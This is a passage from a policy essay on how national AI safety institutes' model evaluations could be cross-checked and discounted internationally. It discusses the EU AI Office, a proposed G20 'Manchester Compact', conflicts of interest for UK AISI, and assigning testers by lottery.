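No existing body has the job of discounting national reports. The network of national institutes has agreed methods and experience of joint tests, and could compare its members' results if they shared them. But its members would be grading each other, and China doesn't belong to it. The European Union's AI Office is better placed in one respect, because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. It could treat American and British reports as evidence, discount them and order its own tests where they disagreed. Somebody else would have to discount its reports on models from the French company Mistral. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, reviews research and could publish criteria for weighing national reports, but it doesn't test models.

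Britain has proposed the most prominent new arrangement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Two of its four guardrails are that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and that developers report incidents quickly and tell governments and the public what they know. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

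As announced, the compact covers checks on developers but not on the institutes that test them. The standards could add those checks with little extra work by requiring every institute to list the released models it has tested, state who could have blocked publication, and give its data to a second institute on request. An agency would then have most of what it needs to decide how much to discount a national report, even if the G20 never agreed on a formula.

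Britain has a stake in the standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents the country as an honest broker, but Google DeepMind is based in London and UK AISI would be writing rules for judging itself. UK AISI could make the claim more convincing by letting another country's testers repeat its work on Gemini. It could ask the Australian institute, with which it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, or Germany, which issued a joint statement on AI safety with Britain in June.

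Someone other than the developer also needs to choose the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. This is meant to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. An international version could assign national institutes by lottery, so that Japan's or Canada's institute tested some American models. That would also produce the paired tests an agency could use to estimate leniency.

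Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Unlike the network, the G20 includes both countries, but Singapore and Kenya are not G20 members. The two governments with the most to lose from a discount would therefore have to agree to it. China might agree more readily than its record on openness suggests, because outsiders can already download and test most of its leading models. The United States, however, would be letting others see tests that it now keeps almost entirely to itself.
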